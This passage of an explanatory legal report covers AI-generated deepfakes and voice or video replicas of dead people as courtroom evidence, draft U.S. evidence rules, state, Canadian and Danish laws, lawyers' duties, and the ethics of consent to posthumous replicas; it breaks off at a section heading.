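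Of the judges who had not faced a challenge, 82% said they would want some initial showing before looking into one, which matches the first step of the draft. A narrow majority also favoured amending the rules. The judges with experience seem less keen. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford-based group that studies digital evidence, reports that only five of the 15 thought changes should be considered. Fifteen people are too few to support much of a conclusion. If they were a random sample, this result would be consistent with true support between about 12% and 62%.

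Starling Lab's account suggests that lawyers' duty of candour may be keeping the number of deepfakes in court low. If so, deepfakes should turn up first where people represent themselves, as in *Mendones*. The Justice Department is surveying administrative law judges, who decide disputes inside government agencies and see many people without lawyers. Someone seeking disability benefits, for instance, might submit an invented medical report, and Rule 901(c) as drafted covers text as well as recordings. But the department hasn't decided whether these judges need a rule or just better training.

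### The October 2026 meeting

On 15 October 2026 the committee met in Boston and opened with a panel on deepfakes. The panellists included academics, a government scientist, a forensic expert and someone who provides litigation support to federal defenders. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She said watermarks will never be completely reliable. She also said each company uses its own, so there is no universal way to check content.

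If Anderson is right, the draft's second step will depend mostly on records of where a file came from. That favours parties with good records. A police department can produce a body-camera file with a complete log, while a tenant may have only a clip that a neighbour forwarded on WhatsApp.

Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, saw the meeting as a chance to examine whether either rule was needed. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* also stressed that any rule had to remain workable for litigants and companies as technology changes.

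Brinsa wrote five days after the meeting that Rule 901(c) was still a working draft that the committee had not approved. The prospects for both rules look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. Neither rule is in force, so federal judges must still handle both kinds of evidence under the existing rules.

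### A cloned voicemail

Suppose a federal prosecutor charges Owen with threatening his former business partner, Priya. She has a voicemail in which Owen seems to say he will burn down her shop. A man who owes them both money made it with a clone of Owen's voice, but Priya believes it is real.

Under the existing rules, Priya can satisfy Rule 901 by testifying that she knows Owen's voice and recognizes it in the message. Hearsay law doesn't help Owen, because the prosecutor offers the message as the threat itself, not to prove that anything in it is true. A party's own words are also not hearsay when the other side offers them against him. Both points assume that Owen said the words, which he denies. He can tell the jurors so, but they will already have heard a voice that sounds like his threatening arson.

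Rule 707 wouldn't apply, because the prosecutor isn't offering the message as the product of AI, and a threat is not the kind of thing an expert testifies to. Rule 901(c) could help Owen a great deal. If he produced a sworn denial, phone records showing that the call came from a number he has never used, and evidence that the debtor had subscribed to a cloning service, the prosecutor would need more than Priya's recognition of the voice. The judge would exclude the message if he or she thought there was only a 40% chance that Owen had left it.

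The same procedure could hurt Priya if the voicemail were genuine. Owen could have called from a borrowed phone, and Priya might have only a copy of the message because she has since replaced her phone. The unfamiliar number and the missing original would support Owen's challenge. Priya might then lose her best evidence through no fault of her own, so the judge should ask why a record is missing before counting its absence against her.

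### The testimony of a dead witness

Now suppose families are suing a warehouse owner in federal court over a fatal fire, and the parties dispute whether a fire door was locked. Rosa, a bookkeeper, escaped the fire but died of an illness before anyone took her testimony. Her son gives a language model years of her emails and has it answer questions in a clone of her voice. The replica says, "The door was locked. I tried it." The families' lawyer discloses exactly how the son made the video and offers it as the testimony Rosa would have given.

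Rule 901(c) doesn't cover Rosa's replica, because the families' lawyer has described it accurately. Shapiro asked in May whether defendants in child exploitation cases could use the rule to exclude images that prosecutors admit are AI-generated. Capra said they could not, because nobody would be offering the images as something they are not.

How hearsay law applies depends on who chose the words. If Rosa had described the locked door in a letter and the replica read it aloud, the statement would be hers and would be hearsay, so the families would need an exception to use it. If they found one, a lawyer could read the letter aloud instead. In a criminal trial, the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses could also keep out a statement that Rosa had made to investigators.

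If her son had written the lines, they would be his hearsay, not hers. Calling him as a witness wouldn't fix this, because he wasn't at the fire.

When an AI model composes the words, there is no declarant, so hearsay law may not apply. The May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes the hearsay rule as probably inapplicable to AI output in general, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee therefore turned to reliability tests.

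A judge could exclude the replica anyway. A lawyer shouldn't be able to avoid the oath and the need for personal knowledge by presenting a witness's account as an exhibit. If Rosa's emails never mention the door, the model's answer is a guess and doesn't make it any more likely that the door was locked. If they do mention it, the answer may be her hearsay in a more moving form. A judge can also exclude evidence under Rule 403 when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. These grounds should be enough, but the judge would have to combine them.

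Rule 707 might give the judge a more direct answer, depending on how courts read it. It covers AI output that would need to meet the expert standard if a witness gave it. The better reading is that the rule applies here, because the software inferred from a body of writing what Rosa would have said if she were alive, and a psychologist who offered that inference in court would have to qualify as an expert. Courts could instead decide that the rule doesn't apply because Rosa would have been an ordinary witness describing a door, but that reading classifies the output by whom the software imitated rather than by how it produced the statement.

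On that reading, the replica fails. Emails that don't mention the door are not sufficient data about it, and nobody has shown that a language model can recover a memory its subject never wrote down. A developer could test the system on living witnesses and compare its answers with their testimony, but even a good average score would be weak evidence of whether Rosa tried the handle.

The revised draft would at least require the families to give notice, so the defendant would have time to prepare. Neither draft addresses whether Rosa consented. The drafts would not have applied to the Pelkey video even if Horcasitas had been sentenced in federal court, because the rules of evidence don't govern sentencing.

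## State laws, court guidance and lawyers' duties

The federal rules are still drafts, so a lawyer who receives a replica must rely on general rules of professional conduct, a few new state measures, and guidance that does not bind judges.

### A replica the night before a hearing

Suppose Marta, the widow in the earlier hypothetical, has a lawyer named Ruth for the drunk driver's sentencing. At 9 p.m. the night before, Marta emails Ruth the recording of her page read in a clone of her husband's voice. Jessica Gattuso, the Pelkey family's lawyer, was in much the same position as Ruth.

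The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Every state has adopted some version of them, and lawyers who break their state's version can lose their licences. Rule 3.3, the duty of candour, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement to a court or offer evidence they know is false. A lawyer who later discovers that evidence she offered was false must correct the mistake, by telling the judge if necessary. *Knowingly* requires actual knowledge, but under the official commentary a lawyer can't ignore an obvious falsehood.

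If Marta wanted to pass the recording off as a voicemail her husband had left, Ruth would have to refuse. An openly synthetic recording is harder to classify because Ruth knows he never said these words, but Marta isn't claiming that he did. In Arizona a victim doesn't address the court as a witness, so the recording may not count as evidence, but Ruth's introduction is still a statement to the court. She can truthfully say that Marta wrote the page and that software is reading it in a copy of her husband's voice, but she can't say that the court will now hear from him.

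Rule 3.3 also requires lawyers to tell the judge about binding decisions against their client's position if the other side hasn't mentioned them. In Arizona, these decisions have included *State v. Horcasitas* since September 2026. A lawyer there who knows about the ruling and wants to play a replica with an invented script must therefore tell the judge about it if the other side hasn't. This duty may do more good than the rest of the rule, because it gives the judge a reason to stop before watching the replica.

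Lawyers must also be competent, which includes keeping up with the risks of relevant technology. The ABA advised in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that lawyers don't need to become AI experts but do need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do. Ruth should therefore watch the recording to the end and ask who wrote the words, which genuine recordings were used to make the clone and whether software changed anything. She must also explain the risks to Marta, including that an appeals court could vacate the sentence and put her through a second hearing. Marta might then prefer to read the page herself.

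The duty of supervision in Rule 5.3 covers people who work for the lawyer. If Ruth had hired a company to build the replica, she would have to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its work met her professional standards. But if Marta's cousin made it himself, the rule probably doesn't apply to him. The Pelkey video also came from the family, so the rule may do little to protect courts from the kind of replica they are most likely to see at a sentencing.

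Under Opinion 512, lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. If Ruth's firm made the clone, it might need Marta's permission to upload her recordings. That permission would protect Marta's confidences, but it wouldn't show whether her husband would have agreed.

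The ABA wrote the opinion mainly for lawyers who use AI in their own work. The opinion is persuasive rather than binding, and its advice on candour concerns faults in court papers, such as invented citations and misstated facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a 2024 joint opinion from the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations did not address anything like the Pelkey video either. The newspaper also reported that a federal judge in Philadelphia had ordered lawyers in 2023 to disclose any use of AI in cases before him. It is unclear whether such an order covers a video that a client made at home.

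### Louisiana's duty of diligence

Louisiana's Act 250, which took effect on 1 August 2025, explicitly refers to artificially generated evidence. State Representative Mike Johnson (not the Speaker of the US House) sponsored it on the recommendation of the state's law reform institute. Mondaq (2025) called it the "first inclusive statewide framework" for AI-generated evidence.

The Louisiana State Law Institute's *LSLI Disposition Sheet for the Code of Civil Procedure* (2025) contains the amended text of Article 371. The article already forbade lawyers to knowingly produce false evidence, and the amendment extends this to evidence "artificially generated or altered by any means". It also requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaks the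 law by offering it without saying so. The penalties are contempt of court and professional discipline.

Louisiana's rule is stricter than the ABA's because it includes the words "should have known." A lawyer who believes a client's fake recording is real has not knowingly offered false evidence, but a Louisiana judge could still hold that lawyer in contempt if a few questions would have exposed the fake.

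The act doesn't define reasonable diligence. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2025) describes a duty concerning evidence that "may be false or artificially manipulated", which suggests that lawyers need to check only suspicious items, but the article itself covers any evidence that a lawyer offers. Expecting a forensic report on every photograph would be unreasonable, so courts will probably ask for more checking when there is more reason for doubt.

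A practitioner's guide described by EDRM (2026), an electronic discovery organisation, suggests checks such as getting the file in its original format, reading its metadata, seeking records from third parties and, where necessary, having the source device forensically examined. The guide covers getting this material from an opponent, but lawyers can usually get it more cheaply from their own clients.

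Article 371 is better read as allowing lawyers to offer openly synthetic material, since it separately punishes offering manipulated evidence "without disclosure of that fact", although read literally it might seem to treat every AI-made item as false evidence. The act therefore does little to limit a labelled replica. A Louisiana lawyer who received the replica of Rosa, the bookkeeper in the warehouse fire case, could comply by explaining how Rosa's son made it, but would still have to overcome the hearsay and reliability objections.

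A companion provision, Article 1551, is meant to raise disputes before trial. Anyone who reasonably suspects that an opponent's exhibit is fake must say so at a pretrial conference or hearing, and a party who has reason to know that its own exhibit is fake must disclose this. Reasonable suspicion is easier to show than the evidence of fabrication that draft federal Rule 901(c) would require. The provision refers to parties as well as lawyers, so it may apply to people like the *Mendones* plaintiffs, who represented themselves. But judges don't have to hold a pretrial conference.

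Article 1551 exempts demonstrative exhibits, which help to explain evidence. An AI replica of a dead driver describing a crash shouldn't qualify for this exemption, just as it wouldn't count as an illustrative aid in federal court. Article 371 also forbids lawyers to deceive the court, with no exemption for demonstrative exhibits.

Both articles belong to the Code of Civil Procedure, so they probably would not apply to a family's video at a criminal sentencing.

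### California and victim impact statements

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 11, which would have given the Judicial Council, the courts' policymaking body, until January 2027 to study AI evidence and adopt any rules that judges needed to assess claims of AI fabrication. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. A month earlier, Judge Kolakowski had dismissed *Mendones* using her existing general powers.

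Under rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, the Judicial Council required any court that allows generative AI in its own work to adopt a policy by December 2025. The policy must require people to take reasonable steps to check the output, and to label any work given to the public that "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The rule does not bind people who file documents with the courts.

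Arizona's legislature passed a victims' rights bill, SB 1326, in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The bill did not address AI. According to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives (2026), it would have let a court order a party who violated a victim's rights intentionally, knowingly or with gross negligence to pay the resulting attorney fees. The most important Arizona law on AI victim impact statements is still the *Horcasitas* decision, which limits their content but doesn't require advance notice.

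Victims' rights differ between states, so what happened in Arizona may not happen elsewhere. Arizona lets victims choose the format of their statements. Jules Epstein, a law professor at Temple University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Pennsylvania victims have a right to give a statement, but judges have discretion over supplementary material such as photographs. A Pennsylvania judge could presumably use that discretion to refuse an AI replica without deciding whether it violated due process.

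The National Crime Victim Law Institute (2018) advised lawyers preparing a video statement to read their own courts' decisions on what is acceptable. Arizona lawyers will now find *Horcasitas*, but in many other states the closest decisions are likely to be about music and photo montages.

### Bench cards for American judges

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports state judges, has worked with the Thomson Reuters Institute on two *bench cards*, short lists of questions that a judge can use during a hearing. One covers acknowledged AI evidence and the other covers unacknowledged AI evidence, a distinction that Grossman and Grimm drew.

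The NCSC card *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* defines AI evidence as acknowledged when its use of AI is disclosed, as with a photograph that a party says it has enhanced. The other card covers cases in which one party offers an item and another alleges that AI may have generated or altered it, so it is useful even when the allegation is wrong, as it was with the police footage in *R. v. Medow*.

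The questions concern an item's source, its metadata, how to verify it and its *chain of custody*, the record of who has held it. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* also advises judges to weigh the item's value against the risk that it will unfairly sway jurors, and to consider appointing a neutral expert in difficult cases. Earlier NCSC guidance (2024) warned that judges might need expert testimony when someone challenges a recording.

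Questions about a recording's origin should remain useful even when fakes no longer have the visible flaws that exposed the *Mendones* videos. They are more useful for a disputed voicemail than for the Pelkey video. Stacey Wales could have answered every question about where the video came from and who had handled it, and the judge would still not have known whether her brother forgave the man who shot him. For an openly synthetic replica, the most useful question is who chose the words and on what basis.

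### Canada's guidance for judges

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, released two documents on 20 October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). One updates its 2024 guidelines on judges' own use of AI. The other helps judges evaluate digital media that someone may have created or altered with AI.

Neither the Council nor its guidance can change the law of evidence, as the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee points out in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), a detailed account of the second document. Judges may still follow the guidance. Eleven courts told the magazine Canadian Lawyer that the Council's principles on AI had shaped their judges' approach to the technology.

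The Council adds a third category, *indirect* AI evidence, for documents that AI helped to prepare, such as affidavits and witness statements. The person who adopts the document remains responsible for it. A judge should find out whether that person reviewed it, can give the factual basis for each statement, and can separate personal knowledge from what the software wrote. Lewis, the hypothetical crash witness, would fail this test on the statement about the headlights. The judge should also consider whether AI has made cross-examination harder, as it would have if the draft had changed Lewis's memory.

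For suspected deepfakes, the Council warns judges not to rely on visible flaws. It expects a party that relies on detection software to call an expert to explain the method and error rates. The Council also distinguishes between whether a file has changed and whether its contents were real to begin with. For example, someone could play a voice clone aloud into a phone's recorder, and the phone would save an unaltered file with accurate metadata.

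Judges should establish who is vouching for a recording. A witness who received a video from someone else can confirm where they got it, but not that the events in it happened. According to Lee, the Council doesn't think judges must always exclude a recording because a witness is missing, though they may give it less weight. The Council encourages people to preserve original files and disclose them early when they can expect a dispute over authenticity.

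For acknowledged AI evidence, the Council suggests the tests that judges use for experts, such as whether the method has a known error rate. It tells judges to consider reliability separately from authenticity. Marta's recording could be found authentic and still fail on reliability, because nobody could supply a meaningful error rate for her page.

Some Canadian courts already have binding disclosure rules. Merminod and colleagues list the Federal Court and courts in Nova Scotia, Yukon and Manitoba among those that require lawyers to say whether and how they have used AI.

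Ontario is drafting rules for AI evidence in civil cases. Under the draft, a party that discloses its use of AI might have to identify the system, its training data and its inputs, and show that the result is valid and reliable. Material that a judge finds to be AI-generated and undisclosed would be presumed inadmissible. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 November that the drafting committee had sent its proposal to the province's attorney general and expected revised text that month.

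The treatment of prompts is the most interesting part for replicas. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, pointed out that asking an AI system about an employee's *lack* of productivity will produce a different answer from asking about the employee's productivity. Similarly, Rosa's son might have told the model that the fire door was locked before asking what his mother remembered. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, so Ontario wouldn't force parties to hand them over, but a judge could exclude the evidence if a party kept them secret. That seems fair, and Rosa's son would have little strategy to protect.

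### Consent and fidelity in these rules

Neither the Louisiana act nor the ABA's rules on candour require the consent of the person portrayed before a replica is used. NCSC's main points for judges and Lee's account of the Canadian guidance don't mention consent either, probably because evidence rules are mainly about whether material is useful and trustworthy. Nobody thinks a court should need a burglar's consent to view security footage of him. But that footage records what he did, while a replica can give a person opinions he never expressed, so the usual reason for ignoring consent is weaker for replicas.

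Fidelity gets more attention, mostly through tests of whether a recording is genuine or a method is reliable. The Canadian question about the factual basis of each statement would be the most practical one for a replica of a dead person with an invented script. A sentencing judge could ask Marta how she knew her husband would want leniency. She might produce a letter or describe a conversation, and if she had only her impression of him, the judge would at least know that.

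### The Arizona Supreme Court's "Daniel" and "Victoria"

*Arizona court explained death penalty ruling with 'dystopian' AI video* (Phoenix New Times) describes how the Arizona Supreme Court makes the videos in which two AI presenters, Daniel and Victoria, summarise its decisions.

The justice who wrote the opinion is responsible for the script. Chief Justice Ann Timmer starts hers by giving ChatGPT the opinion and asking for a version for the public at an eighth-grade reading level. She edits the result and sends it to the other justices, who can change it before approving it. Alberto Rodriguez, the court's communications director, then turns the script into a video with software from Creatify. "It's our voice in better-looking people," Timmer told the newspaper.

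This process handles consent and fidelity well. The court uses licensed avatars, and the justices approve the words the presenters deliver on their behalf. The court also releases each opinion alongside the video, so anyone can check whether the summary omits an important qualification.

The court announced publicly that both presenters were AI creations, but disclosure to viewers was less clear. A video about a death penalty case began simply, "Hello, I'm Daniel". Timmer thought the avatars looked real until you had watched for a little while. She chose video partly because young people get their news from short clips on their phones, and those clips can easily be separated from the page that explains them. Daniel could introduce himself as an AI presenter and say that the justices had approved the summary.

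California's labelling rule might not require even that. The picture and voice are wholly synthetic, but Timmer edits the script, so a court could argue that the video doesn't consist "entirely" of AI output.

A video released on 5 August 2025 caused the first real backlash. In it, Daniel announced that the court had upheld the death sentence of Jasper Rushing, who had murdered his cellmate. Destiny Garcia of Death Penalty Alternatives for Arizona called the video "a blatant form of dehumanization" and thought a person should deliver such news. Timmer said the criticism was fair and that the court might add warnings or use older, more serious-looking avatars, but it planned to keep the presenters.

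The critics quoted by Phoenix New Times objected to the presenter, Daniel, rather than the accuracy of the summary. One was appalled that Daniel seemed to be smiling. The justices had approved the script, and Timmer said the court never meant to sound "gleeful", so the smile presumably came from the software.

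## Who can consent to a replica of a dead or absent person

Likeness laws, unlike the rules on evidence and lawyers' conduct, require permission for a replica. But legislators wrote these laws largely to protect actors and musicians from unpaid imitation, so they are of limited help to a court deciding who may speak for a dead person.

A living adult can usually give permission directly, as Representative Jennifer Wexton did for the clone of her voice. When the person has died, is in a coma or can't be found, authority might come from the person's earlier instructions, a legal representative, the heirs who own rights in the likeness, or a relative's moral claim to speak for someone they loved. Different people often hold these forms of authority.

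### Four sources of authority

The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his name, voice and likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years after his death. In October 2025 his daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. Her claim is a moral one, and she would still have it if the foundation licensed the videos.

A person's own instruction is the best authority because nobody has to guess what the person wanted, but its usefulness depends on how detailed it is. Stacey Wales's nine-minute recording for her family suggests that she would accept a clone of her voice, but it doesn't show whether she would want the clone to address a judge.

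A legal representative acts for someone who can't act for themselves. An agent with a power of attorney can pay the bills of a man in a coma. That power ends when he dies, and his executor can then sell his car. Neither the agent nor the executor can testify for him about what he saw. Victims' rights laws often let a representative address the court for a child or an incapacitated adult, but the representative speaks openly as herself.

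Relatives have a moral claim because they knew the person and suffered the loss. Pelkey's family had this claim, as did the parents who approved scripts for the Shotline. It is a strong reason to let relatives speak about the dead, but a much weaker reason to let them speak *as* the dead, because grieving relatives still lack any information the person never gave them.

### Owning a likeness

Likeness rights are property, and owners can sell them. Authentic Brands Group, a brand-management company, bought the rights to Marilyn Monroe's image in 2011. The company can decide which products her image advertises, but it learned nothing about her opinions by buying the rights. An heir may know far more about a dead person's opinions than a company does, but only because of their relationship, since inheriting the rights adds no such knowledge.

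A licence protects the maker of a replica from a lawsuit by the rights owner, but it doesn't make the script accurate or require a judge to hear the replica.

Likeness laws also don't apply to a false attribution unless it uses a face, a voice or some other protected feature. If a chatbot writes a letter expressing a dead man's supposed forgiveness, a statute on digital replicas won't cover it. Defamation law won't help either, since American courts generally don't allow claims for defaming the dead.

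### Testing the laws on a courtroom video

Suppose Marta's husband Daniel, who was killed by a drunk driver, had a brother called Viktor. Marta's page asks the judge for leniency, and Viktor thinks she is wrong about Daniel. He makes his own replica, in which Daniel demands a long sentence, and plays it at the hearing without asking her. He makes no money from it. Marta has inherited Daniel's rights and wants to sue. In each row of the table, the family lives where that row's law applies.

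| Law | Which dead people it protects | For how long | Viktor's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Performers, and people whose likeness had commercial value | 40 years | Almost certainly not covered |
| California | People whose likeness had commercial value | 70 years | Probably not covered |
| Tennessee | Anyone | At least 10 years | Possibly covered |
| NO FAKES bill (not in force) | Anyone | 10 to 70 years | Possibly covered |
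| Denmark (2025 draft) | Anyone | 50 years | Possibly covered |

New York strengthened its law in December 2025. According to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*, makers of expressive audiovisual works must now get the heirs' consent before using a dead person's digital replica. But Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains that the statute protects only people who lived in New York when they died and who either performed for a living or had a commercially valuable name, voice or likeness. Daniel fit neither category. Commercial value can arise because of the death, however, so a victim whose case became famous might qualify.

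California's AB 1836, signed in 2024, applies to replicas in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording", as Wolff explains in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*. Viktor's video could be one, and not selling it wouldn't protect him from liability. The minimum award is $10,000. But California also requires commercial value, and Skadden (2024) lists exemptions that resemble fair use, including news and public affairs.

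If a person leaves no instructions, California passes these rights to a spouse, children or grandchildren, or to parents if there are none of those, regardless of how well they knew the person. Siblings do not inherit the rights, whereas in Arizona a murdered man's sister can address the judge as a victim.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) is broader. One provision in the Tennessee General Assembly's *HB2091* covers advertising and fundraising. Another makes people liable for knowingly making someone's voice or likeness available to the public without permission, which must come from the executor or heirs if the person is dead. Federal courts had limited the older Tennessee statute to advertising and promotion, but Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to these laws, concludes that they can't read the current statute that way.

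Viktor would have two reasonable defences in Tennessee. He could argue that a courtroom audience isn't "the public", although most hearings are open to anyone. He could also rely on the comment and criticism exemptions in the Tennessee Code's *§ 47-25-1107*, which apply as far as the First Amendment protects the use. A plea to a judge about punishment could plausibly qualify.

Most states also give people who take part in court proceedings a privilege against civil suits over what they say there. A judge might well extend it to a replica played at a hearing, but would be less likely to extend it to a copy posted on YouTube. So Marta could have a better claim over the upload than over the showing that affected someone's prison sentence. Even if she won, she would get money or an order to stop, and by then the sentencing judge would already have seen the video.

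### The NO FAKES bill

On 18 June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES bill, which would create a national right over digital replicas (Donaldson, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January.

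The committee text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would protect every human being, "living or dead", whether or not anyone ever made money from their likeness. This protection would last ten years after death, and heirs could renew it in five-year periods, up to 70 years in all, as long as they kept the likeness in public use. Someone who knowingly showed an unauthorised replica to the public would owe at least $5,000.

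The bill exempts news, commentary and biographical portrayals, including partly fictional ones, unless a portrayal gives the false impression that the person really took part. It has no exemption for court proceedings, but Viktor could call his video biographical. An AI label is no defence under the bill, but it would still help him by making a false impression less likely.

Its rules on permission are stricter for living people than for dead ones. A living adult must personally sign the licence, and the committee removed wording that would have let a representative sign instead. On a plain reading, nobody could license a replica of an adult in a coma. A court must approve any licence for a living child. If the child has died, the heirs can sign without court approval, although the child is no better able to object.

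### Denmark's proposal

Denmark chose copyright law to give everyone control over realistic imitations of their face and voice. AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) translates the 2025 draft, which covered all natural persons, including foreigners, and was due to take effect on 31 March 2026. The government later moved that date to 1 July, but the bill was introduced only in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

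Denmark's draft would restrict publishing an imitation. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, explains that the draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, except for misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Viktor's video isn't satire, so the main question would be whether playing it in court counts as publication.

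The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the draft requires consent "from the person who is imitated". Read literally, this would mean that only permission Daniel gave while alive would count, so Marta could not consent for him. That would be stricter than the American laws and closer to what a court should want. But the draft is mainly meant to make platforms remove imitations, so it would do little to help a defendant when one is shown in court.

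### Whether the dead can be wronged

These laws leave open whether an invented statement wrongs the dead person or only upsets the living. Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher, philosophers who both wrote about posthumous harm in 1984, thought the dead could be wronged because people have interests that don't depend on what they experience. For example, a woman whose husband betrays her is worse off even if she never finds out. On this view, a man who spent years campaigning against long prison terms had an interest in what became of that work, and using a replica of his voice to call for the maximum sentence damages that interest.

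The usual objection, from Epicurus, is that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. It also seems impossible to say when the harm happens, since the person died before anyone made the replica. Pitcher answered that the victim is the person as he was when alive, and that this doesn't require the future to cause the past. If the world ended during the next presidency, it would already be true that the current president is the second to last. In the same way, later events can make it true of a living person that his efforts will come to nothing.

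A further objection is Lee Kovarsky's doubt that the dead could have a right of expression. This is a good reply to the claim that Daniel has a right to address the judge, but a weaker reply to the claim that others shouldn't invent his views, because the second claim only requires people not to do something.

Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that the dead can't be harmed, and that the duties people feel towards them have other sources, such as the interests of survivors. If so, a replica that comforts a widow and deceives nobody may not need her late husband's permission. This argument works well for private mourning but less well when relatives disagree, and it seems to leave people without close survivors unprotected. A supporter can reply that everyone alive benefits from knowing that others won't attribute invented statements to them after they die, so a general rule against doing so would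 protect those people too.

Grieving families may not like it, but if only the interests of the living count, the defendant's interests count too. He could spend extra years in prison because of a script that consoled somebody else.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm take a more practical approach in *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024). Their subject is AI systems that imitate a particular person, and they propose conditions under which making and using one is permissible:

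- the person gave informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it does at least some good;
- people who deal with it know what it is;
- its makers take suitable steps to limit the risks;
- the occasion doesn't require the real person to be present.

Marta's recording does some good, and she could label it properly, but Daniel never consented. The condition about presence is harder to apply. Courts accept letters from victims who aren't in the room, but those letters contain the victims' own words, so authorship seems to matter more at a sentencing than presence does.

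Danaher and Nyholm offer these conditions as jointly sufficient, so a replica that fails one of them, such as a museum's replica of a general who died in 1815 and can't consent, isn't automatically wrong. One might object that the consent condition is too easy to satisfy, because a man who ticks a box at 30 has little idea what software will say in his name decades later. Requiring consent to *continuing* use partly meets this objection for the living, who can change their minds, but people have to set any limits on use after their death while they are still alive.

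### What the public thinks

In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024), Masaki Iwasaki, a law professor at Seoul National University, tested how much dead people's wishes affect public approval of digitally recreating them. Participants read about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car crash and whom a company could recreate. The recreation was acceptable to 58% of those who read that she had agreed to it while alive and to 3% of those who read that she had refused.

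About 40% of Iwasaki's participants didn't find the recreation acceptable even when the woman had agreed to it, and 59% opposed being digitally recreated themselves. Most people die without having said anything on the subject, so if these participants were typical, a rule that treated silence as consent would be wrong more often than right.

Bereaved people may not be keen on replicas either. In a 2023 YouGov poll for Theos, a British think tank, 14% of respondents agreed they would find comfort in interacting with a digital version of a dead loved one. Younger people were more open to this, so the figure may rise. Both surveys concerned private use. People might be stricter about a replica in court because it could affect the defendant, or more lenient out of sympathy for the victim's family.

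### Two siblings and one brother

Daniel also had a sister, Elena, who disagrees with Viktor. Viktor has kept a text message in which Daniel said that a drunk driver who had killed a colleague's son should never get out of prison. Elena remembers that Daniel was himself convicted of drink-driving at 22, and that he often said the judge who kept him out of prison had saved his life. Both are telling the truth, and each is sure what Daniel would have said about the man who killed him.

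If a likeness law covered the video, Marta would decide whether to allow it. She agrees with Elena, so she could license a merciful replica of Daniel and forbid a vengeful one. She would be using a property right to choose which of her husband's supposed opinions the judge heard. If she licensed both, the contradiction between them would at least make it obvious to the judge that neither was Daniel.

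Other ways of choosing aren't much better. A family vote would show only what most of the family believes. A compromise script asking for a moderate sentence would give Daniel an opinion that neither sibling thinks he held. The judge could try to work out who knew him best, but the hearing would then become a dispute about Daniel's character, and even the person closest to him could guess wrong.

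Hospitals have a similar problem when relatives disagree about how to treat an unconscious patient. Many American states rank the relatives and tell whoever comes first to choose as the patient would have chosen. Doctors need an answer, because even doing nothing is a decision about the patient's body. But a sentencing hearing can go ahead without Daniel's opinion, so there is no good reason to appoint someone to supply it.

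Viktor and Elena can instead speak for themselves. Viktor can read out the text message, and Elena can describe the conviction. The judge would know that Daniel had been both harsh and grateful on the subject of drunk driving, which is more than either replica would have conveyed. The siblings would lose the emotional force of Daniel's voice, but they would not have to agree on a script.

### What an advance instruction should specify

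Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who study AI ethics at Cambridge, suggested in 2024 that companies ask customers whether they had ever discussed with the dead person how that person wanted to be remembered. A lawyer could ask a client the same question before a hearing. But a remembered remark such as "I wouldn't mind" is a poor basis for a courtroom video, and a written instruction would be much better.

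Most importantly, a person's instruction about their replica should specify where its words may come from. A man who would happily have his letters read aloud might be appalled by a script his brother wrote, and more so by a chatbot that answered questions as him. The instruction should also specify the occasions, since permission for a family gathering isn't permission for a sentencing or a lobbying campaign. It should name someone to approve each use and cover what happens if that person dies or refuses. It should also list forbidden subjects, require a clear introduction and state when to delete the replica.

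Daniel might have written:

> If someone kills me, Marta may have a copy of my voice read things I wrote or recorded to the sentencing judge. She may choose the passages but not add to them. She must tell the judge and both sides in advance that the voice is a copy. Nobody may use it to ask for a longer or shorter sentence. If Marta can't or won't decide, nobody may use it. Delete the copy when the case ends.

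This would rule out both Marta's page and Viktor's video. Marta would also have nothing from Daniel about the man who killed him, because Daniel couldn't have written about that in advance.

Daniel should review the document from time to time. Under the NO FAKES bill, a living person could grant a licence for at most ten years, so it might be safer to put the instruction in a will. He should also sign it in front of witnesses, because after his death anyone with a clone of his voice could produce a fake recording of him agreeing to something else.

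## Experiments on labels, persuasion and guessing what a person would say

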